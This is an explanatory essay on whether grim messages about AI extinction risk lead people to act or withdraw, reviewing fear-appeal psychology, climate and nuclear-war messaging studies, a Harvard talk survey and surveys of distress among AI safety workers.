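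The cases also can't be turned into a rate without knowing the size of the community. Four psychotic episodes in five years would be alarming in a group of 200 people but unremarkable in a group of 20,000, and it is not obvious which number to use for a community that anyone can join online. The ordinary distress of people who find the future frightening is a separate matter, and may be a fitting response to that future.

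But some of this criticism doesn't depend on a rate, or on whether the risk is real, because abuse is wrong even in a group that is right about AI. Valentine thought that two decades of trying to frighten people into action had led some members to believe that the end justified the means, and to deceive others about what their projects were for. He admitted that his own past was not spotless. He also complained that members dismissed outsiders as "NPCs", video game characters that no player controls. A commenter asked for prominent examples and suspected that the word was common only on the fringes and on Twitter. If Valentine is right about the deceit, a real risk makes it more dangerous, because members who believe that humanity depends on their organisation have a reason to keep quiet about its misconduct.

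The community also has nobody whose job is to notice when a member is becoming ill. During a discussion of psychosis in *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, Lopez compared the community to a Latter-day Saint ward, a local congregation whose leaders have recognised duties towards its members. Someone from CFAR replied that they were unsure in what sense the community had leaders. As CFAR returned to public activity, they wanted to be clear about which roles they would not take on, so that people did not wrongly believe they would "catch things". This is honest, but members who live, work and socialise with one another may have no one else who would notice. An employer or workshop organiser could name someone for members to go to. That person would need to know when to call a doctor, but would not need expertise in AI risk.

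## Whether frightening messages lead to action or withdrawal

Much of the disagreement over grim messages is about what frightened people do, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s. They use the term *fear appeal* for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. In a famous 1953 experiment, researchers tried to persuade ninth-graders to brush their teeth, and a highly threatening lecture about dangers such as oral cancer worked less well than a much milder one. Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti described this experiment in *Scared stiff* (1986), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists advising peace activists on how to talk about nuclear war. Textbook writers cited the experiment well into the 1970s as evidence that moderate fear persuades people better than strong fear. Later researchers found little support for this, and by 1986 social psychologists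 were coming to think that the scariest messages got the greatest response.

### Acting on the danger or managing the fear

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, wanted to explain why fear appeals often work but sometimes backfire. She introduced her extended parallel process model in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, and applied it to environmental and technological dangers in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995). In her account, a person who hears a warning goes through these steps:

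1. They judge the threat, meaning how bad it would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they pay no more attention.
2. If it frightens them, they judge *efficacy*, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.
3. If they think they can avert the danger, they try to. Witte calls this danger control.
4. If they think they can't, they try to get rid of the fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. Witte calls this fear control.

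The size of a threat determines how strongly people react, and their belief that they can do something about it determines whether they try to reduce the danger or just their fear. For example, someone who is worried about skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will wear it at the beach, while someone who is just as worried but thinks it is too late will avoid thinking about skin cancer.

Some warnings fail because they never make people feel threatened. In 1988, for example, American officials announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but hardly anyone responded.

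Witte expected people to switch from danger control to fear control at a *critical point*, where the threat begins to seem greater than their ability to deal with it. People who are confident in a response never reach that point, so a more frightening message only motivates them more. People reach it immediately if they think nothing would help. If the threat grows but their confidence doesn't, people who think they can cope with a moderate threat become more willing to act for a while, and then give up. If this is right, a writer who raises the stated probability of catastrophe from 10% to 90% without giving readers anything more to do could make active readers passive.

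This prediction is hard to test because threat and efficacy have no common unit. Researchers can ask people to rate both on a questionnaire, but a 6 for threat and a 5 for efficacy are not amounts of the same thing. So whenever a message fails, it is easy to say afterwards that threat must have exceeded efficacy.

Witte put nuclear fallout and reactor accidents among the hazards that people dread and feel they can do little about, and a catastrophe caused by AI probably belongs there too. She thought people living next to a reactor might deny the danger, ignore it or protest angrily, all of which she counted as fear control. That makes sense if the goal is to get residents to follow safety instructions. But when only governments can remove a threat, protest may be the most useful thing an ordinary person can do. Geoffrey Miller recommended moral outrage to effective altruists for this reason,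 so he would favor the kind of protest that Witte counted as fear control.

Witte's practical advice is easier to accept. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But when pollsters asked people living near two French nuclear power stations what they wanted to know, only 11% mentioned the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Another 43% asked about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation. Witte concluded that the authorities should have given people clear and specific instructions, much as tcelferact later asked people who write pessimistic posts to do.

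### What the health experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a fear appeal with others who received a less frightening one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, fear appeals moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29). With an effect of that size, the average person in the frightened group scores higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the appeals had no effect. The effect is modest, but the paper found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

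"Appealing to Fear," a 2015 meta-analysis, found that fear appeals work less well when they don't tell people they can do something about the threat, but it didn't support the stronger claim that such appeals make matters worse. It also found no support for the idea that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones. Fear appeals worked better when they asked for something people could do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for something they had to keep doing, such as exercising. That is mildly encouraging for a writer who wants a signature or a donation, but less so for one who wants readers to change careers.

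These results do not settle whether a grim post with no advice will paralyse its readers, because people may still have hope when a message leaves out efficacy. Smokers already know that they could stop smoking and that it would help, whether or not a leaflet reminds them. As Witte pointed out, people who get no information about efficacy rely on their past experience and existing beliefs. Someone who has just learned that AI might kill everyone has no experience to rely on, and someone who reads "Death With Dignity" also learns that its author expects nearly every plan to fail. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared fear appeals with and without a statement about efficacy, which is weak evidence about the effect of telling people that there is probably no remedy.

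The health studies are also weak evidence about distress. Only 71 of the 248 measured fear, usually just to check that the message had frightened people, and such a check doesn't show whether someone was still miserable a month later.

There is less evidence about behaviour than the overall average suggests, because that average includes attitudes and intentions. A later review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes to vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. Its researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and the two groups were equally likely to get vaccinated.

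Psychologists also still disagree about whether frightening messages work in general. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back decades and describes opponents who think such messages make people defensive and work only in very rare cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues have more data, so the average effect on attitudes and intentions is probably real. It is less clear whether the effect extends to people who are already very frightened.

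### Why existential risk may be different

Sandman and Valenti thought activists should be careful about applying research on fear appeals to nuclear war. In a typical experiment, the audience cares too little about something like seat belts, and the researcher uses fear to make them care more. For ethical reasons, hardly anyone has studied what fear appeals do to people who are already terrified. Even researchers who try to frighten people have limited success. One review found a correlation of only 0.36 between the fear in a message and the fear in its audience. In a few experiments with anxious audiences, mild messages worked as well as strong ones, and sometimes better.

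Sandman and Valenti argued that graphic descriptions of house fires may persuade someone to buy a smoke alarm but are useless to a person whose house is burning. Many LessWrong readers in 2011 were more like the person in the burning house, and XiXiDu certainly did not need anyone to make him care more.

Existential risk also differs in what one person can accomplish. Someone who stops smoking reduces their own risk even if everybody else carries on. But nobody can do much about their own risk of dying in a global catastrophe without reducing everyone else's too, and that takes the cooperation of many people. Suppose that a million letters to governments would raise the chance of an AI treaty by ten percentage points, and that the treaty would reduce the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. On average, each letter raises the chance of a treaty by one in ten million, which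 most people would regard as no chance at all. With eight billion people alive, the expected benefit of one letter is

(0.1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 lives

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same letter can seem both pointless and compulsory. A person who asks whether their letter will work has almost no sense of efficacy, so Witte would expect them to manage their fear instead of writing it. Someone who thinks in terms of expected utility has a strong reason to write the letter, and then to keep writing more even when they need sleep. The health experiments are a poor guide to how either person will respond.

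### Belief, sharing and work in 63 countries

Climate change resembles existential risk in that nobody can stop it alone, and researchers have tested far more messages about it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person either to one of eleven messages and exercises that behavioural scientists had proposed, or to a control group that read a passage from a literary text. They then measured four outcomes, and no single approach was best for more than one of them:

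- Belief in climate change increased most, by 2.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, when the researchers made climate change seem less distant.
- Support for climate policies increased most, by 2.6 points on a similar scale, among people who wrote a letter to a member of a future generation.
- Willingness to share climate information on social media increased most, by 12.1%, when the researchers tried to arouse negative emotions.
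- No message or exercise increased the amount of work people did to get trees planted.

The tree-planting task was deliberately tedious. People could work through up to eight pages of numbers, picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished. Arousing negative emotions appeared to reduce the number of trees, as did writing to a future generation and making climate change seem closer, although each of those last two had been the best method for another outcome.

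The drop in tree planting may have had more to do with boredom than with fear. The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who have already spent a while on a survey may not want to spend longer sorting numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five of the eleven seemed to increase tree planting, but arousing negative emotions was not among them. Most of the five concerned other people, such as how many scientists agree or how social norms are changing. The adjustment was exploratory, so boredom remains only a possible explanation.

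The effects on belief may also have been small because people in the control group already rated their belief at about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. Most people have thought much less about extinction from AI, so a message about it could move their beliefs further.

The contrast between sharing and tree planting matters more for an online community. If frightening posts get more shares but do not lead to more work, writers who judge their posts by shares will learn to write frightening ones and may overestimate the good they do. Tim Tyler suspected that warnings about AI spread in this way. A share may still reach someone who will act, but the climate experiment gives no reason to assume that the person who shared the warning will do anything else.

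### Letters from a child who does not exist yet

Perhaps people need a more personal message. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) on American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under. Some read a neutral report on two possible versions of 2050, one in which governments had acted on climate change and one in which they had done little. Others read about the same futures in letters that an AI had written in the voice of a person living in 2050. For a third group, the AI wrote in the voice of the parent's own child, now grown up. These parents supplied the child's name, age, gender and location for the AI to use, and chose a picture to represent the child.

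Both kinds of letter made parents more concerned for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies. The letters also had no clear effect on whether parents kept a 50-cent bonus at the end or donated it to a charity that plants trees. Donations were 4 percentage points higher among parents who heard from their own child than among those who read the report, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points lower to 10 points higher. The researchers also found signs that the letters made the good future seem less likely, which may have weakened any motivation that came from the extra concern.

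Every letter described both a good future and a bad one, and the comparison group also read about both, so the study did not test fear alone. It shows that parents can feel more for people in the future without doing more for them, at least when the action is a small donation a few minutes later.

Parents also seem to have been less likely to finish the letters than the report. The main analysis covered 1,654 parents who had read about both futures, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. If the researchers assigned about the same number of parents to each group, roughly 82% of those who got the report read both parts, compared with 64% of those who got a stranger's letter and 59% of those who got one from their child. Parents may have found the letters upsetting, or they may just have found them long or tiresome to click through. If the less interested parents were the ones who gave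 up, the letters should have looked more effective than they were, but they still had no clear effect.

Cheerful messages may not prompt action where frightening ones have failed. Xu (2026), in *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse*, analysed 364,118 Twitter posts from before, during and after climate campaigns such as Earth Day. During the campaigns, the share of posts with happy language rose by about 5 percentage points, while the share with words about taking action fell by about 11. The rise in happy language was statistically uncertain, and some of it may have been people wishing one another a happy Earth Day. Xu measured only words, so the study can't show whether the people who posted felt happier or did less.

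### Nuclear war and "The Day After"

Peace activists in the early 1980s had the same argument that LessWrong users had thirty years later. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, travelled from town to town describing what would happen if a small nuclear warhead exploded there. Insiders called the speech a "bombing run". Thousands of activists said it had brought them into the movement. But in 1984 the director of the doctors' organisation that Caldicott had revived said the time for such speeches had passed. The director had realised this when someone interrupted one of them to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

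Sandman and Valenti thought that most people who did nothing about nuclear war were numb, rather than indifferent or consciously afraid. "Psychic numbing", a term they took from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, is an active effort not to feel a fear that would otherwise be unbearable. This effort leaves people little energy to act, and more horror only makes them try harder not to feel it. Sandman and Valenti's "wager" was that frightening speeches reinvigorate the committed and wake up the apathetic, but torment people who are already terrified or numb.

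This would explain why "Death With Dignity" moved one reader to work on alignment and another to tears. But numbness is hard to distinguish from indifference, because numb and indifferent people will both tell an interviewer that they are not very worried. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and compared the average American to a friend with a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer. The friend rarely thought about it, believed she could do nothing to change her odds, and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial. The average American thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely in the next ten years but did not expect to survive one.

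Fiske summarized what Americans did about the threat of nuclear war as "Most people do nothing." She also pointed out that most people rarely do anything political besides vote, if they vote at all. Their inaction over nuclear war may therefore need no special explanation, and anyone who assumes that every silent citizen is hiding terror will probably be wrong about many of them.

In November 1983, more than 80 million Americans watched ABC's "The Day After", a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. Many researchers surveyed people before and after the broadcast, though they could not randomly assign people to watch it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, interviewed members of the public two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the later interviews, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to. They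 also felt more passive about the prospect of nuclear war and less able to do anything to prevent it. Witte would expect people in this state to withdraw. Yet they were more likely than before to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

The same people became both more hopeless and more willing to act, which is hard for any simple theory to explain. They may have wanted to act because they were upset, or they may have given interviewers the answer that seemed decent. Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film, and Schofield and Pavelchak thought the huge publicity was partly responsible.

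Researchers also disagree about whether the film reduced people's sense of their political power. Fiske's review, which drew on many studies, including early reports by Schofield and Pavelchak, concluded that the film had essentially no effect. The 1989 paper reports a decline. The film is therefore mixed evidence that frightening messages make people feel helpless.

It is clearer that few people acted. According to Fiske, the White House, Congress, the television networks and the newspapers did not receive large numbers of letters or calls. Some people rang a free antinuclear number or contacted campaign groups, but mostly to ask for information. People thought about nuclear war more often for a few weeks, but the effect faded. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed people nationwide by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after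 the film. They also looked at how many people contacted politicians, the network, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They found no new movement against nuclear weapons.

The film helped President Reagan, whose arms build-up the peace movement opposed. This was the one change that surprised Crossen and colleagues, who described it as people rallying round the flag. People frightened about AI may similarly decide that their own country should build the most powerful AI before a rival does.

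### What activists had in common

In the studies that Fiske reviewed, activists against nuclear weapons thought about nuclear war more often than other people did, several minutes a day, and pictured it in more detail. In several studies they reported more worry and anger, but less hopelessness. They believed that citizens working together could prevent a war, and their friends and family usually approved of their activism.

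Survivalists were just as convinced of the danger, but they thought that nobody could prevent a nuclear war and that a prepared person could survive one. They stored food and built shelters, and they said they were not worried. Both groups did what they thought would work. A grim conclusion can therefore lead people to prepare for a disaster as well as to protest, depending on whether they think it can be prevented.

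These comparisons cannot show that feeling effective makes people act. Activists may feel effective because they have been active, and Sandman and Valenti thought the influence runs both ways. People who collected signatures had noticed that passers-by were more likely to read a leaflet after signing a petition than before, perhaps because they now wanted reasons for what they had done. Sandman and Valenti therefore advised organisers to begin with a small action that is easy, public and likely to succeed, and to avoid making newcomers feel that they know or care too little. They also recommended anger at those responsible, love for whatever people want to protect, and hope.

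They also described how people can lose hope. In 1982 the campaign to freeze the number of nuclear weapons attracted millions of new activists because it offered them something they could believe in. By 1985 many had stopped believing a freeze would happen. Some found other ways to work for peace, and others went back to doing nothing. An experiment that measured people's intentions ten minutes after a hopeful message would not detect this later loss of hope.

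PauseAI suggests that speakers remind indifferent people that their friends and family would die too. A study from the early 1960s provides some evidence for this, since it found that threats to people's families were better at winning support for fallout shelters than threats to the people themselves. But Sandman gave different advice to a fire manager in Oregon in *Prescribed burn outrage management and wildfire precaution advocacy* (2013). He suspected that people can bear to imagine a wildfire in "our" neighbourhood better than one engulfing their own homes and loved ones, which may be so terrifying that they deny it could happen. The two pieces of advice are compatible if PauseAI's is for people who feel too little and Sandman's is for people who feel too much.

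Caldicott herself told an interviewer that most of the time she did not think about nuclear war, and that she sewed for her children and made cakes. Sandman and Valenti thought this much numbing could help a person act. On that view, Michelle Hutchinson's habit of not looking too hard at her grief is a normal part of sustained work on a terrible subject.

### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from academics and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

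Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people the same questions at the start and end of a public event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the researchers could match, the median rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%.

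The median makes the change sound bigger than it was. It is the middle person's answer, so it can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle move up. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. People who had heard little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

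The audience was very unlike the public. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. When Rethink Priorities asked British adults in 2024 to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, about 9% mentioned AI without prompting. A talk that persuades a Harvard audience might bore or annoy people who would not have chosen to attend.

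There was no control group either. Some people may have raised their estimates because they thought the organisers wanted them to, although the survey was anonymous. Soares had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. They may have left early or not bothered with their phones, and nobody knows whether the talk had upset them.

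The event is decent evidence that an hour of argument can make some newcomers more pessimistic. It doesn't show whether they became unhappy or took any action, because Kestin and Soares did not measure mood, intentions or later action. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose to 96%, but people can agree with that without doing anything about it. Public interest faded within weeks of "The Day After", and the same could easily have happened here.

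A warning can change what people believe without making them surer of what to do, so it matters to measure both. In a randomised experiment reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people different warnings about using AI for health information. Some saw only a standard disclaimer, and others saw a series of cards describing particular risks. The cards reduced people's trust in AI (*d* = −0.45) but did not make them more confident about when to rely on it, and people who were less fond of analytical thinking became less confident. Confidence failed to rise even though the subject was less frightening than extinction and people could avoid the risk by not asking a chatbot about their health.

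Researchers could test the effects of a talk like Soares's by randomly assigning people to hear it with a specific request at the end, to hear it without one, or to hear a talk on another subject. They could ask about beliefs and mood beforehand, the next day and three months later. They could also count how many people wrote to a politician and how many opened a follow-up email about AI. The groups would have to be large, because most people do nothing after a talk. To have a good chance of detecting an increase from 2% to 4% in the share who write a letter, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group.

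The studies differ in which of the four outcomes they measured:

| Study | Acceptance | Distress | Action | Continued attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes | Fear, in 71 of 248 studies | Intentions and behaviour | No |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Belief and policy support | No | Willingness to share; work to plant trees | No |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | Policy support; likelihood of each future | Fear and guilt about climate change, straight afterwards | Donation of a 50-cent bonus | Only whether parents read about both futures |
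| Schofield and Pavelchak | Probability of nuclear war and of surviving it | Feelings about nuclear war; desire to survive it | Intentions | How prominent the issue was in people's minds |
| Crossen and colleagues | Views on defence and nuclear war | Contacts with counselling services | Contacts with politicians, the network and antinuclear groups | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Probability of catastrophe; confidence; priority | No | No | No |
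| Zhou and colleagues | Trust in AI for health information | No | No, only confidence about when to rely on AI | No |

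## Whether people who accept the conclusion become unhappy or passive

Experiments on frightening messages are weak evidence about people who have believed for years that humanity may not survive. Some of these people work on the problem full time, and in 2026 Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed a group of them. The results started an argument about whether the prospect of extinction was the cause of their distress.

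### What the workers reported

Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, posted a notice on the EA Forum inviting people to take a survey about the psychological challenges of working on problems such as existential risk, climate change, animal welfare and global health. People who had given up such work could also take part. The team asked whether people had psychological difficulties with the work, what kind, how serious they were and what had helped. All answers were anonymous.

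Rodriguez says about 80 people responded. In the full transcript from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation she works for, Greenberg says that between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years. They picked their problems from a list, and the median person picked six.

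| Problem | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

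Fifty-two percent said these problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. Greenberg explained this by saying that people can struggle a great deal without having either disorder.

The most common problems are about work and duty, and fear of death is the least common. One respondent wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives." XiXiDu had made the same complaint fifteen years earlier. If these workers are typical, a less frightening forecast would do little to help most of them.

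The respondents may not be typical, because a notice about psychological challenges attracts people who have them. A list of difficulties also prompts people to report ones they would not have brought up. About 9% mentioned fear of death when asked to describe their difficulties in their own words, while 22% ticked it on the list. Rodriguez recalled that a question about how hard the work had been on people's mental health had no option for those it had helped, and that a couple of respondents complained, including one who had been badly troubled by hopelessness until they started the work. With only 80 respondents, the true figure for anxiety could also easily be 11 points above or below the reported 54%.

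Other flaws make the distress look smaller than it is. The team wanted to hear from people who had burned out and stopped reading the EA Forum, but those people would probably never have seen the notice.

A larger survey had more positive results. In *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism reported that most respondents to a 2022 survey of effective altruists thought their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. David Moss of Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between people who focused on the long-term future, which for most of them means existential risk, and people who focused on nearer problems such as poverty.

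This is the best evidence against the simple view that the grim conclusion makes people miserable, but it is still not very good. A person can work on the long-term future without expecting a catastrophe, and AI has advanced a lot since 2022. The community health team also pointed out that people who had left because of bad experiences were probably missing from the data, and that nobody had compared effective altruists with similar people who never got involved.

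### Whether the job or the subject is to blame

When someone posted Greenberg's figures on the EA Forum as evidence of a serious problem in AI safety, Zsolt Kelly Bene questioned whether the field was unusual. He had asked a chatbot for comparable figures from early-career academia, which were similar. For example, 45% of Greenberg's respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, and the chatbot reported that 51% of postdoctoral researchers in a survey by the journal *Nature* had considered leaving over their mental health. Bene thought the idea that people suffer because their work is so momentous was partly true, "but it's also flattering". His less glamorous explanation was that AI safety, like academia, has long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers.

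The chatbot's comparison is weak because Greenberg's respondents ticked a box for hopelessness or depression, whereas researchers who study students usually count how many score above a threshold on a clinical questionnaire. The results for students also vary widely. The chatbot gave figures of about a quarter for depression, but in *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, 702 of about 1,225 students (57%) scored above the threshold for moderate-to-severe depression, and 34% did so for anxiety. The review *Suicide in Chinese Graduate Students* cites a *Nature* survey in which 40% of PhD students in China, and 36% of those elsewhere, had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their PhD.

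These figures support Bene's case more than the chatbot's figures did. If very few of Greenberg's respondents had a clinical disorder, they may have been healthier than many doctoral students, most of whom study subjects that pose no danger to anyone. But Greenberg didn't say how many "very few" was, and the most depressed people may have been the least likely to fill in his survey.

Another forum user drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. This user argued that early-career academics have bad pay, too many rivals and no job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as anxious and lonely without those pressures, the user reasoned, something else must be causing it, most obviously the subject of their work.

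This argument is reasonable if the jobs are secure, but Zsolt Kelly Bene replied that many are not. He cited one estimate of about 1,100 full-time jobs at organisations devoted to AI safety in 2025, and another of 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many of them lasting only a few months. He acknowledged that a count of jobs and a yearly count of places are not directly comparable. He also cited a follow-up by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, of 18 people five months after their extended fellowships ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed. Eighteen people are too few to represent the field, and he could find no proper census of who has a stable job. But given these figures, nobody can assume the field is free of academia's pressures.

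People who think the subject itself adds a burden rely mostly on personal observation. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov reports patterns among his clients that he considers highly specific to the field. He knows what they worry about, but he meets them only after they have joined the field and asked for help, so it is harder for him to know whether they would have been just as anxious in another field, such as chemistry. The forum post *Knowing too much alone* compares AI safety workers with climate scientists, whose distress grows as the evidence accumulates and who know few people able to listen without dismissing their distress or making it worse. Its author was looking for a study of AI safety workers and did not know of one.

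Both sides could be right, since a person can dread the end of the world and also worry about a three-month contract running out. It matters how much each contributes because the remedies are different. Funders could reduce the worry about contracts for everyone in the field at once by offering longer grants. Dread of the future calls for the kind of individual help that Ruby and Duleba describe.

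### Four explanations for the same unhappiness

Suppose researchers established that people who accept the grim conclusion are unhappier than others. There would be at least four possible reasons:

1. The belief makes them unhappy.
2. Unhappy people find the belief easier to accept.
3. The jobs that believers take make them unhappy.
4. The field attracts people who were anxious already.

The pension essay *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, by an EA Forum user called tobyj, describes a case that the first explanation does not fully account for. In spring 2021 tobyj met a miserable PhD student in machine learning. The student thought AI was going to kill him, and nobody in his laboratory took the idea seriously, which made him feel lonely and "a bit crazy". A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, but he still thought AI would probably kill him, so that belief cannot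 have been the whole cause of his misery. Leaving the laboratory may have helped, as may the end of the pandemic lockdowns, which tobyj had suspected of making the student lonely.

The belief can be pleasant for a while. Rodriguez told Greenberg that she felt a kind of high when she first became convinced of existential risk, because she had learned something important and could work on it. Therapists she consulted said this was common, and that some people later slip into a constant, low-level state of emergency. A survey of people in their first months of holding the belief might therefore find that it cheers them up.

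The second explanation has some support from *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025), which asked members of the American public about AI's effects on themselves and on society, and measured their personality and mental health. People who were less neurotic, less lonely, more agreeable or more comfortable with technology tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably. This fits Valentine's claim that old fears draw people towards stories of doom. But believing that AI will be bad for the world may also make people more anxious, and a survey of this kind cannot show which causes which. Most participants also disagreed that AI would take over the world, so their mild differences of opinion may have little in common with those between a researcher who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 90%.

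The evidence for the third explanation comes mainly from outside the field. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* found more depression and anxiety among researchers who worked longer hours, were lonelier, held perfectionistic standards or felt like impostors. Greenberg's respondents describe much the same experiences. These are correlations too, and depressed people may work longer hours because their work takes them longer.

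The fourth explanation is plausible but has almost no direct evidence. Greenberg says he has always looked for things that could go wrong, and used to spoil his weekends with worry when he was younger. The community health team suggested that conscientious people who think deeply about the world's problems might otherwise have felt doomed about something else, such as climate change or refugees.

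People who blame their unhappiness on a grim belief may be wrong about the cause. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky discussed people who say they are in despair because the universe is only a dance of atoms. He suspected that most such despair has an ordinary cause. In his example, someone stuck in an unhappy relationship tries skiing, chocolate and charity work, but none of these help because they don't change the relationship. The person has stopped believing that the relationship can be fixed, so they no longer think of it as a problem. They notice only that nothing makes them happy, and they blame the universe. Yudkowsky advised such people to keep looking for the change that would make them feel better. After commenters objected, he added that brain chemistry can cause depression in someone whose life is otherwise fine. One of the commenters had been in despair from the age of eleven until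 their early twenties for no reason they could find.

tobyj seems to have taken this possibility seriously. In February 2023, when tobyj was waking most mornings with a vague sense of doom, the possible causes included the difficulty of making AI safe and the speed of OpenAI's progress. They also included winter darkness, a general tendency to anxiety, and the lack of funding for the project tobyj lived on. At Easter tobyj told the family about the danger from AI and was relieved, and noticed that this was easier to talk about than career worries.

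But Yudkowsky's argument applies less well to extinction than to meaninglessness. He listed problems that people should rule out before blaming their unhappiness on the universe. One was approaching death, which he thought cryonics could address. Someone who expects AI to kill them within ten years has that problem, and cryonics won't help if nobody survives to keep the bodies frozen. His essay therefore gives people a reason to check whether some of their dread comes from an unpaid bill or a bad relationship, but not to assume that all of it does.

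### People who stop, and people who only stop saving

In 2023 a content writer who described herself as a lurker on the EA Forum asked its users how they coped. She had tried ChatGPT and worried that it would take her job. Looking for reassurance, she came across an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google, and then the Yudkowsky podcast whose title had upset tcelferact. She was soon spending every free moment looking up experts' estimates of when AI would arrive and how likely it was to kill everyone, which was like getting diagnoses from thirty different doctors.

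She said she was "paralysed by the thought" that she could do nothing, since she knew only school mathematics and a little web design. She also found it hard to save money, look after her mental health or find a job she liked. Her distress and passivity went together, as Witte would predict for someone who sees a large threat and no useful response. But the content writer had not accepted the grim conclusion, and not knowing what to believe was a large part of her trouble. She also said that she was prone to existential anxiety and had worked herself up over other worst cases before, so her story fits more than one of the four explanations. One reply pointed out that, as a writer, she could help by explaining the subject as she learned about it.

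A commenter on LessWrong had the opposite experience. They had thought for several years that AI would more likely than not destroy humanity, and their mental health had been fine. They saw no reason to expect otherwise, since people who stop believing in heaven seem to manage, and so do old people. They had looked for evidence against this and found that depression is common among the terminally ill. But terminal illness usually also brings pain and disability, while life may keep improving until AI kills everyone. The commenter also suspected that people suffer more if they have heard that such beliefs are terrible for them. The commenter did not say whether they were doing anything about the risk, and someone who is calm about it may be working hard or may have stopped caring.

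Whether people act may depend less on how bad they think the odds are than on whether they think they can change them. Another LessWrong reader, who had made several efforts that year to help with public persuasion, thought superintelligence was possible and could kill everyone. But this reader found Yudkowsky's near-certainty demotivating and doubted they would bother if the chance of death were 99.5%. The reader wrote that a fixed 99% "calls me to make peace". The reader was predicting how they would act on a belief they did not hold, and such predictions are often wrong. Yudkowsky, who holds something close to that belief, later wrote a book calling for a halt.

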